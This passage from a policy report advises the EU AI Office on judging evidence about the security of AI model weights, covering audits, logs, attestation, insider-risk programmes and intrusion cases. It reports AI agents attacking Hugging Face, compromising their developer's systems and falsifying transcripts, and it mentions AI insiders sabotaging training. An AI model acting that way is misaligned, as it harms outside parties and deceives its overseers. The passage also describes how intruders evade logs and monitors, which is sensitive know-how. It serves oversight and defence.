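Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible. They thought it might be ready by late 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. So for now, the Office should expect reports from reviewers who assumed the company was honest. That assumption is often reasonable, and the fine for misleading answers gives providers some reason to be honest.

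The levels measure confidence in the audit as a whole, so they can mislead a reader concerned about model theft. Much of the access at AAL-1 consists of querying the model, which reveals almost nothing about who can copy it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a company may protect its public service well but leave its weight storage and training systems comparatively exposed. An auditor who examines only the service will then underestimate the risk.

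The levels are based on whether the company could be deceiving the auditor, but a state attacker may be deceiving both of them. Suppose an intelligence service has taken over the monitoring system and removed its own activity from the logs. The company would hand over those logs in good faith, and an AAL-3 auditor, who assumes that the monitoring works, would probably miss the intruder too. The tamper-evident records of AAL-4 should help against an outside intruder as well as a dishonest company. A provider that already keeps such records for the systems that hold its weights has better evidence than the overall level of its audit suggests.

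Security reports also lose value as they age. If a provider moves its weights to a new data centre, even an accurate review of the old one may be irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters, such as a company's security posture, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major changes.

### What outsiders have published about AI developers

No leading developer appears to have published a full outside review of how it protects its model weights. The public material is mostly companies' descriptions of reviews, or outside reviews of other risks.

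Anthropic's 2025 report on its security standard says that third-party audits of the initial design "revealed important suggestions" for improvement, but it doesn't name the auditors or describe the suggestions. The Office would want those findings, since an important suggestion could be to clarify a policy or to fix a flaw that lets one employee take the weights. Because the report describes the audits as covering the initial design, it is unclear whether anyone outside the company later checked the finished controls.

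In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with an appendix on weight security. It is a self-assessment, but it shows how redaction can make security evidence less reliable. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people, and Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. A reader therefore can't rely fully on any of the ten. Anthropic also excluded attacks by states using new chains of software flaws, and stated in the appendix that no leading developer could currently stop them.

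Outside reviews have gone further on other risks. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The reviewers saw non-public material and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also led a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk of the companies' own AI agents going rogue. Both show that large developers can share confidential material with outsiders and accept an unwelcome result. Neither is evidence about theft by a state, although a provider might attach them to a reply as independent assurance.

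### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so it is a good guide to what to look for in other reports.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed seven questions with the company, mainly about what the agents did and why. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

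They reconstructed how hundreds of agents coordinated the attack. To estimate how much they had missed, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Someone investigating a theft of model weights could use the same method, for example by taking a random sample of large transfers from the hosting company's records and looking for each one in the provider's own logs.

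They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. These falsifications were small and easy to spot, but a skilled human intruder might make ones that are harder to detect.

More time on site led the investigators to revise their account substantially after each return visit. OpenAI had planned for one two-day visit, and on the first two visits the investigators worked with only about 285 transcripts. Until the third visit, they mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project. Even at the end, they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and expected that some errors remained. The Office should ask how many days reviewers spent on the evidence, and who or what read it.

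According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model, which the company had deactivated.

For the Office, the most important limit of METR's report is its scope. The report did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, the planned repairs, or a later stage in which agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. It therefore can't show whether anyone could have reached model weights, and OpenAI could not fairly cite it on that point. An Office official who read only the title might assume that the report answers this question.

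Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover missed incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts after a similar problem and reported three incidents. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January.

### Who chose and paid the reviewer

The Code's glossary defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. An ordinary fee probably doesn't count as dependence, since otherwise no commercial firm would qualify. A firm that earns half its income from one AI developer is harder to call independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3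 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

Reviewers can still feel some pressure when they charge no fee. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits and depends on companies letting it in again. In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few reviewers admit this much, and the Office should assume that others feel the same pressure. The Office also has a small conflict of interest, since METR provides it with technical assistance.

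Control over the text matters as much as money. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private report to the company had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. In return, METR could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without marking the cut. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes negotiations over editorial restrictions that lasted until October. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protection for confidential information. The Office needs to know whether a contract lets the provider approve the conclusions, which would conflict with the Code's definition of independence, or only remove details such as a server's address, which is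 reasonable.

Someone other than management can choose the reviewer. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report. Anthropic also asks outside reviewers who see the unredacted text whether its redactions are appropriate, and the Office could request their comments.

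### How a narrow brief can flatter a provider

A reviewer could truthfully write, "We found no way for an external attacker to reach the model weights," even if the engagement letter shows that the review lasted one week, started without an employee's account, and excluded the research cluster. A state attacker would begin by stealing an employee's account or recruiting someone who has one, then go straight for the research cluster, so the review would not have tested this attack.

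Reviewers and companies can also disagree about the terms they agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six evaluators from Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers, were to spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. The final report might not mention such a dispute, so the Office should also ask for any access requests that the provider refused.

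A review can also cover many test runs and still be narrow in scope. After Anthropic announced its search of 141,006 test runs, the office of US Representative Casar asked which period, models and types of test the runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The fourth incident showed that there were more than three.

A summary of findings needs to state how severe each one is. A company that fixed 38 of the 40 problems a reviewer found can truthfully report that it closed 95% of them, even if the remaining two let a single employee copy the weights.

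A provider can also commission several reviews and submit only the most favourable. If five reviewers each had an independent 20% chance of favourably reviewing a company with weak security, the chance of at least one favourable report would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The Office should therefore request a list of all outside security reviews from the past two years, including any the provider ended early.

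| Request with the report | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Engagement letter and later changes | Systems, period, assumed attacker, and the company's rights over the text |
| Selection and payment | Who chose the reviewer, the fee, and other work for the provider |
| Limits on access | Systems the reviewer did not see, and requests the provider refused |
| Full findings with severity | Who set each severity, and by what scale |
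| Drafts, or a list of changes | Findings that disappeared or became milder after the company commented |
| Management's response | Which findings it accepted, disputed or decided to live with, and who decided |
| Proof of repair | Current settings, or a new test by the reviewer |

Evidence of a repair has to show the current state of the system, because a ticket can be marked "closed" without the problem being fixed. If the finding was that 400 accounts could read a backup of the weights, the proof is a current list of the accounts that can read it.

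Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, when a provider refuses them access without a good reason. The Office can't go quite that far, because it has to prove a breach before it can fine a provider. But it can treat the systems the reviewer couldn't access as unexamined and ask the provider about them directly.

### Secrecy and candour

Providers can reasonably object that a detailed report shows a thief where to start. Letting reviewers in is already a risk, and every further copy of the report adds to it. To limit the risk from reviewers, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, recommends time limits on outsiders' access and a matrix that matches each kind of access to its risks.

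For many findings, the provider can leave out the details a thief would most want, such as the server's name and the exact steps. This doesn't work for design weaknesses, because the basic description is itself useful to a thief. For example, "An administrator can approve their own request to copy the backups" would be worthless to the Office if it were any vaguer. The Office can read such findings on the provider's premises until the provider has fixed the weaknesses.

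The second objection is that reviewers will write less candidly if regulators read everything. A company's lawyers could ask reviewers to deliver bad news by phone, which would leave both the engineers and the Office with a worse record. Appendix 4.5 makes most outside reviews optional, so a provider could also stop commissioning them.

This argument is stronger for drafts than for final findings. Engineers need written findings to fix anything, so a reviewer can't leave out much without failing the client. Even for drafts, the harm isn't certain. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report, with an appendix on the differences, and its verdict was still blunt. But METR charges no fee, and a commercial firm hoping for repeat business might be more cautious.

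The Office could ask for a list of changes between a reviewer's draft and final reports, and request the drafts only if a serious finding became milder without explanation. Telling providers in advance that the Office will judge them by how quickly they fix serious problems would also help, because counting findings against a company gives it a reason to hire reviewers who find little.

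## Access logs and other technical records

Outside reviewers rely heavily on a company's own technical records, and the Office can ask for some of them directly. The most familiar is the access log, a file in which a computer records certain user actions, one per line. Each line usually gives the time, the account, the machine that sent the request, the file, and whether the computer allowed the action. A line might show that an account called "eval-07" read 40 gigabytes of a weight file at 03:12 on 4 March. It wouldn't show who was using the account, why they needed the file, or where the data went next.

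Companies choose what to log, because recording every action on a large system is expensive. The Code gives them little direction. In Appendix 4, Samwald and colleagues call for alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, which are hard to produce without some kind of log, but they don't mention access logs by name or say how long to keep them. The Office should start by asking what the provider records on each system that holds weights, and how long it keeps each record.

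### Raw records and summaries

A raw record comes straight from a machine. A summary reflects someone's choices about what to include.

| Record | What it contains | Raw or summary |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Each use of a system or file, by account and time | Raw, if the provider exports it unedited |
| Registry of weight copies | Devices and locations that store weights | Usually a summary that staff maintain; closer to raw if software scans the storage |
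| Permission list | Accounts and programs that can read the weights | Raw if it comes from the live settings, a summary if someone typed it up |
| Key-use record | Each use of the keys that decrypt the weights | Raw |
| Outbound traffic volumes | How much data left each system, hour by hour | Raw from the network equipment; monthly totals and graphs are summaries |
| Alerts and their handling | Each alarm, who looked at it and what they concluded | The alarm is raw, the conclusion is an analyst's judgement |
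| Remote attestation report | A chip's signed account of the software its machine started | Raw, and hard to forge |

Summaries are easier to read than the records themselves, and they are often all the Office needs. But a statement such as "We found no unauthorised access in the past 12 months" is the provider's conclusion, and "unauthorised" may cover only access by accounts that lacked permission. It would then leave out an intruder who used a stolen account that had permission.

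Permission lists tend to leave out people who could give themselves access to the weights, and a useful list includes them. An administrator who has no right to read the weights may be able to join a group that can read them, and someone who can restore backups can create a new copy.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets one computer check what software another is running. In a typical design:

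1. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of each program it loads. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The checking computer sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.

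The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. A provider can also release the key that decrypts the weights only to machines that pass the check. In that case, the list of refused machines is also worth requesting.

The Office could supply the random number itself to be sure the reports are new. Article 91 may not oblige a provider to use the Office's number, since doing so creates new evidence, but a provider that already uses attestation could do it in minutes.

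An attestation report confirms that a machine started the approved software. The software may still contain a flaw that a state attacker knows about, and an intruder may take it over after it starts. Each report covers only the machine that produced it, so if the registry lists 1,000 machines that hold model weights and the provider hands over 940 reports, the Office should ask about the other 60.

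### What logs can prove

Logs are strong evidence on narrow questions. A permission list with its change history shows which accounts could read the weights on a given date, so it can settle whether a contractor kept access after a project ended.

Logs can also show whether staff followed a rule. If the provider requires two approvals before anyone exports weights, software can compare every export in the storage log with the approval records and find any that nobody approved, provided the log is complete.

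The third use is to check whether the provider noticed an event that the Office already knows about. Before releasing a model, a provider has to copy the weights to the machines that will serve customers, so the storage log should contain large reads shortly before the release date. If it contains none, the provider has either sent the wrong log or failed to record some of the access. For a known break-in, the Office can ask when the first alarm went off, who looked at it and what they did.

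### The Microsoft intrusion of 2023

The theft of Microsoft's signing key, which a Chinese group used to read American officials' email, closely parallels a theft of model weights, because a thief can copy either and leave the original in place. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of American officials and industry experts, describes how one log exposed the intruders and how missing logs left the theft of the key unexplained.

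Microsoft's systems give each user who logs in a token, signed with a secret key. The intruders used a key from 2016 to sign their own tokens. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid for a premium log that recorded access to individual emails, and had written its own alert for unusual activity in that log. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but analysts investigated. American government experts later concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Most victims had not bought it, and Microsoft could not supply them with past entries.

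A model provider could get a similar benefit by logging at a point everyone must pass through to read the weights, such as the service that hands out decryption keys. Someone would still need to follow up on the alerts. The Office can ask how many alerts the provider had in a quarter, how many it closed as false alarms, and why.

Microsoft could not tell from its own records how the intruders got the key. It examined 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer, and nine months later it still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen. Microsoft suggested in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It had no logs of the theft, which it attributed to its retention policies. In March 2024 it added a correction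 saying that it had never found a crash dump containing the key.

Microsoft dated the start of the email access to 15 May 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that earlier access could not be ruled out because Microsoft's standard log retention period was 30 days.

The intruders signed their tokens with their own software, so Microsoft's signing system had no record of them. Similarly, a thief who copies both the encrypted weights and their key can decrypt the weights on another computer, and the provider's key-use record won't show it. The Office should ask whether anyone can export the key from the chip or server that holds it.

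The Board found a useful safeguard at Google, which records most login tokens in a database when it issues them and so can recognise a token it never issued. Comparing two records in this way can expose an intruder who would not show up in either one alone.

The Board also recommended that cloud companies log all access to their most sensitive keys, analyse the logs continuously, and keep them for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards. It thought ten years or more might suit some logs. For access to customers' ordinary business data, it recommended a default of at least six months. These recommendations don't bind AI providers in Europe, but model weights resemble the keys much more than the ordinary data, so the six-month figure is the wrong comparison for them.

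### How a state attacker can leave a clean log

A more recent campaign shows how much a patient intruder can do without setting off alarms. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins at American law firms and technology companies and attributes them to suspected Chinese groups. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues investigated the cases for Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant. The intruders used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM to get back in.

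The intruders put the malware on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines. Companies often leave such equipment out of their inventories and central logs, and it usually can't run standard security software. In at least two cases the intruders cloned virtual machines that held passwords or handled logins. They never switched the clones on, so the security software inside never ran. One management server's log shows a clone being created and deleted within half an hour, but a defender had to know to look there. Intruders could use the same method to copy a virtual machine that stores model weights.

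The intruders often logged in with legitimate accounts and downloaded entire collections of source code through the normal web page. A log of such a download would be complete and accurate, and would still look like a record of an employee at work. Watching for odd behaviour by real employees may help, but that is the job of an insider-risk programme.

The intruders also deleted the account they had created to install their program. In several cases they deleted the program too, and investigators found it only in old backups. A provider that keeps backups of its servers may therefore still have evidence that an intruder has deleted from the servers themselves.

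Yoder and colleagues found no internet address that the intruders had used against more than one victim, so a search for addresses known from other break-ins would have found nothing. The Office should therefore ask whether the provider also searched for suspicious behaviour.

A clean log is weaker evidence that no theft occurred if the attacker knows how to leave one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Office thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a provider's weights, and that logs always look clean if nothing happened. If the suspects are ordinary criminals, and 20% of their thefts would leave clean logs, a clean log lowers that chance to about 2%. If the suspect is a state, and 80% of its thefts would leave clean logs, the chance falls only to about 8%.

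### Retention and dwell time

The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, a period security specialists call the dwell time. If a provider keeps its logs for 180 days and discovers such an intruder on day 393, the logs from the first 213 days of the intrusion are gone.

| Logs kept for | Days lost from a 393-day intrusion | Share of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 363 | 92% |
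| 90 days | 303 | 77% |
| 180 days | 213 | 54% |
| 1 year | 28 | 7% |
| 2 years | 0 | 0% |

The lost days include the break-in. In many BRICKSTORM cases, investigators could not establish how the intruders had got in because the evidence had expired. A company in that position can't be sure it has closed the route they used. An intruder may copy the weights later, since finding them takes time, but could easily do so within the first 213 days.

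*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median dwell time, the period before an intruder is detected, at 14 days across Mandiant's 2025 investigations and 122 days for espionage cases. A provider with 180 days of logs would therefore have the full record of at least half of those espionage cases. The figures exclude undetected intruders, so true dwell times are probably longer. The report advises companies to keep logs well beyond the standard 90 days.

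A provider could keep its records of weight access, key use, permission changes and outbound volumes for years and delete bulkier logs sooner. Providers can reasonably object that keeping everything for two years costs too much, but the most useful logs for this purpose are small. If accounts read the weights 10,000 times a day and each entry takes up 500 bytes, a year of entries fills less than two gigabytes.

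Signatories of the Code have already accepted part of the argument. In one of its recitals, Samwald and colleagues note that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the provider learns of the incident, and conclude that providers need to track that information beforehand.

### Limits on outgoing data

At 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, a thief can send out a one-terabyte file in about nine days. That traffic would barely stand out at a large data centre, so the logs could show no alarms even after a complete theft. If the network limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days, and an intruder who stayed for 393 days would leave with less than 40% of the file.

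Evidence that a provider enforces such a limit can therefore be more useful than a log without alarms. An alarm works only if someone has predicted what theft looks like, whereas a limit slows any transfer that passes through it, including one from a valid account.

The 1,000 days are a best case for the provider. A thief could first shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the time to 250 days. If the limit applies to each machine separately, an intruder who controls ten machines needs only a tenth of the time. Someone who can copy the file to a portable drive doesn't need to use the network.

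A commercial service also has to send answers to its customers. If it sends 100 million answers a day of two kilobytes each, 200 gigabytes leave every day, so it cannot keep to a total limit of 1 gigabyte. A thief who could hide weights in 1% of that traffic would need 500 days to take a terabyte. The provider can apply the strict limit to every other connection and allow only answers on the customer connection, with a limit for each customer.

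For each system that holds weights, the Office should ask for:

- the current limit and the device that enforces it
- the people who can change it, and every change over the period
- transfers that the limit blocked
- exceptions, for example when the provider moved weights to a new data centre

The limit gives little protection if an intruder can take over the device that enforces it. The documented setting also doesn't show whether the limit holds under attack, but a red team can test this.

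### Asking for logs

A request for "all access logs for the past year" would produce more than the Office's few readers could get through, and the provider could dispute it as more than strictly necessary. The Office would do better to name the systems, using the provider's own registry of weight copies, and to give exact dates and a time zone. The list should include backups, network appliances and the servers that manage virtual machines, given where the BRICKSTORM intruders hid.

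Logs from sampled dates can miss a theft, even when the Office chooses the dates itself. If it picks ten random days from a year in which a thief spent nine consecutive days copying weights, it has about a 22% chance of picking at least one of the nine. A theft spread over more days is more likely to fall on a sampled date, but it leaves less evidence in each day's logs.

The Office can make up for this by asking the provider to run a few defined searches over the whole period. Useful searches would list every transfer of more than five gigabytes from the named systems, every change to the permission list, and every account that existed for less than a week. The provider should hand over the search commands with the results, because a small change in a command can leave out inconvenient entries.

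To check that a log is complete, the Office can look for a known event, such as the copying before a release. Many systems number their entries, so a gap in the numbers shows that entries are missing. If a system normally produces thousands of entries an hour, an hour with none needs an explanation. The cause may be routine, such as a full disk or a software update, but the provider should have recorded it at the time.

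To check that nobody has altered the log, the Office should ask who can edit or delete it. Anyone who controls the server that holds the weights can alter a log kept on it. It is safer to send each entry immediately to a separate system that has different administrators and doesn't allow changes. Some systems also calculate a fingerprint of each entry together with the previous fingerprint. To hide a change to an old entry, someone would have to recalculate every fingerprint from that entry onward.

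A provider could also send the Office the latest fingerprint each day, a short code that doesn't reveal the log's contents. If the Office asks for the log a year later, it can recalculate the fingerprint and see whether the log has changed. This check would not detect an intruder who stopped an entry from reaching the log. The arrangement also requires the provider's cooperation, since Article 91 doesn't clearly cover it.

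Access logs show when employees work and sometimes where they are. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, confirms that EU data protection law applies to personal data handled under the Act. The provider can replace names with code numbers in these logs too, as long as it keeps the list that links the two.

If the provider replaces names with codes, each person needs the same code in every log. If it deletes the names or uses new codes in each file, the Office cannot tell that one account joined a group on Monday and copied the weights on Tuesday. The logs should still show the person's role, the account type and the date they left the company. Coded logs may still be personal data, because the provider can identify the people in them, so the Office's duties to protect and delete what it receives still apply.

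### Could the Office demand a live feed?

A live feed of logs would solve the problem of short retention, because the Office would have its own copy before the provider deleted anything. Article 14(4) of the European Commission's implementing regulation seems to allow one. It covers "real or near real-time information" that companies share through software interfaces, with the Commission defining the methods and duration.

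The provision is a weak basis for a feed on its own. It regulates how companies transmit the information they share, but does not oblige them to share any. The implementing regulation is based on the parts of the AI Act about evaluations and fines, not on Article 91, and it can't create a power that the Act lacks. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) links the provision to access during model evaluations, which is the more natural reading.

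The AI Office would have a better case for demanding an ongoing feed of log entries during an evaluation under Article 92 than through an information request under Article 91. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, and the regulation allows access to the infrastructure that hosts it. That access could include a temporary feed if the evaluation needed one. Under Article 91 alone, the Office would have to argue that "information" includes entries that don't exist yet, and a court might well disagree. A provider could also agree to a feed voluntarily, or as part of commitments that the Commission makes binding.

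CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, asked the Commission in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) to delete the clause or at least consult providers on the method. The final text allows the Commission to first invite the provider to propose other methods, but does not require it to.

A permanent stream of raw logs would create a serious security risk, because anyone who broke into the Office could learn which accounts and machines matter at each provider. A daily feed of a few numbers would carry much less risk. It could include the outbound data volume per system, the number of accounts that can read the weights, and the fingerprint of the day's log. The Office could also read this feed with its current staff.

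### Switching off logs during an evaluation

Under Article 2(3) of the same regulation, the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's own access to a model. This power applies only to evaluations under Article 92, so the Office can't use it in an ordinary request for information. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

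The rule is meant to prevent the provider from monitoring the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) called it "welcome and proportionate", because a provider that sees the questions could adjust the model's behaviour to them.

CCIA Europe objected that the rule conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55(1)(d) to protect the model, and possibly with duties to other regulators. It proposed keeping the logs and testing in a controlled environment under confidentiality commitments.

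The final text limits the power to what is necessary "to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process". The draft that PPC Land quoted already had this condition, so it was not a concession to industry. The draft also referred to disabling "and removing" the logging measures, but the Commission cut "and removing" from the final text.

The objection is strongest when the evaluators get access to the weights or the hosting systems. If the provider stopped logging there, an intruder who knew the dates could copy the weights unrecorded or pretend to be an evaluator. But the condition allows a narrow order. To keep the test secret, the provider has to stop recording the evaluators' questions and the model's answers, though it can usually keep recording how much data leaves the building and which machines receive decryption keys. Similarly, the Code bars signatories from storing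 or analysing private evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

An evaluation can therefore leave a gap in the logs that is not the provider's fault. The provider should keep the Commission's order and record which logs it switched off, on which systems and at what times, so that anyone reviewing the logs later can distinguish this gap from one left by an intruder.

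## Insider-risk programmes

A spy with an approved account looks like any other employee in an access log. An insider-risk programme is the set of rules and checks that a company applies to its staff and contractors, and it is meant to identify such spies.

An insider is especially useful to an intelligence service because someone already authorised to read the model weights doesn't have to break in. A state can recruit an employee, get an agent hired, or coerce someone, for example by threatening relatives who live in its territory. Criminals rarely have such leverage over an employee's family or the patience to wait years for an agent to be promoted.

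Past cases give some idea of how common each route is. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner et al., 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Department of Defense. Only nine had sought a job in order to steal. Someone had approached 24 of them, 47 had offered their services unprompted, and five cases involved blackmail. A background check at hiring would therefore have found little in most of these cases. But a well-trained agent may be harder to catch than a volunteer, so the true share of planted agents could be higher.

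### The parts of a programme

| Part | How it works | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The company checks identity, work history and any criminal record | Appendix 4.4: background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access |
| Least access | People get only the access their job needs | Appendix 4.3: approval of each person, checks at least every six months, few people with direct access |
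| Two-person rule | Nobody can copy the weights alone | Nothing specific |
| Monitoring | Software flags unusual behaviour, such as large downloads at night | Appendix 4.5: intrusion-detection tools and a team to follow up alerts |
| Reporting channel | Staff can report a colleague's behaviour or a suspicious approach | Appendix 4.4: training on how to recognise and report insider threats |
| Departure checks | The company ends access and reviews what the person recently copied | Nothing specific |
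| Integrity tests | Testers offer a fake bribe, for example, and see who reports it | Appendix 4.5: periodic tests |

Appendix 4.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also covers AI models acting as insiders, including by sabotaging training.

A signatory could comply with Appendix 4 and still let one researcher, acting alone, copy the model weights. But the safeguards in Appendix 4 serve the Security Goal, which must cover insiders. The Office can therefore ask a provider that has no two-person rule or departure checks how it meets that goal.

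The Code also leaves "personnel integrity testing" undefined. To a security team it may mean a staged offer of a bribe, but personnel departments use similar words for a questionnaire about honesty. A trained agent would easily pass the questionnaire, so the Office should ask what the test involved.

### Evidence that a programme works

A policy, a 99% training completion rate and a "Head of Insider Risk" show that a programme exists. A provider can produce all of them in a few months without making theft any harder. Evidence that the programme works comes mostly from how its numbers change over time.

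The most useful number is how many people can read the weights, including administrators who could give themselves access. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign service has a 1% chance each year of recruiting any one of them. Its chance of recruiting at least one in a year is about 98% if there are 400 such people (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) and about 33% if there are 40.

That comparison makes the provider look safer than it is, because a service with fewer people to choose from will work harder on each of them. If the chance per person rose to 3%, the combined chance for 40 readers would be about 70%. Cutting the number of readers is still worthwhile, and the provider can watch 40 people more closely than 400. The Office should ask for month-by-month figures, since a provider might remove accounts just before it replies and restore them afterwards.

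| Measure | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened and closed | What started each case, how long it took and how it ended | No cases may mean that nobody is looking |
| Time to end access | The longest delay as well as the median, including for people who changed teams | A median of two hours can hide an account that stayed open for five months |
| Two-person approvals | The number refused, the time each took, and whether the approver came from another team | Approvers may say yes to everything |
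| Integrity tests | How many people the testers approached, how many reported it and how fast | Staff may have known that a test was coming |

Integrity tests can give a rough estimate of the chance that at least one employee would report a real recruitment attempt. Suppose testers posing as recruiters approach 50 employees and 20 report it, a rate of 40%. If an intelligence service then approached five employees who each independently had a 40% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The true chance is probably lower, because a real service chooses its targets carefully and may begin with a friendly offer of consulting work.

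Removing access quickly does little to stop someone who has planned their exit. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes Brian Orr, a computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory. After losing access in 2011, Orr retired and took sensitive data about the network that controls military satellites, then sold it to an undercover FBI agent for $5,000. A good departure check therefore reviews what the person copied over the previous several months, and the Office can ask how many months the check covers.

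### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. His indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), lists many of the safeguards that a provider might include in a reply to the Office: guards, cameras, two-factor logins, staff training, and software that monitored certain transfers out of Google's network. The company also had an alert for when someone logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Prosecutors had a reason to make the list long, because U.S. law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

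Google also restricted the secrets to people whose work required them, but Ding was one of those people. According to the indictment, Ding copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023, by which time the account held more than 500 confidential files.

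The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* gives the total as more than 2,000 pages. Neither document mentions model weights. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, without telling Google about either.

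Google first noticed Ding's uploads in December 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator on 8 December that the files were only evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement that no copies remained. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, a colleague scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China, so Google's records falsely showed Ding in the office. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. A two-person rule can fail in the same way if the second person approves requests as a favour.

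Ding also downloaded the stolen files to a personal computer that month, less than two weeks before resigning and therefore after signing the statement. On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Google then searched Ding's network history and found the older uploads, 587 days after the first one. It had kept the records but had not searched them for these uploads before. The indictment mentions no such search on 8 December, when Google already knew that Ding had moved files to a personal account.

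This suggests the Office could ask how far back a provider searches when it catches an employee moving files, and whether it searches before accepting the employee's explanation.

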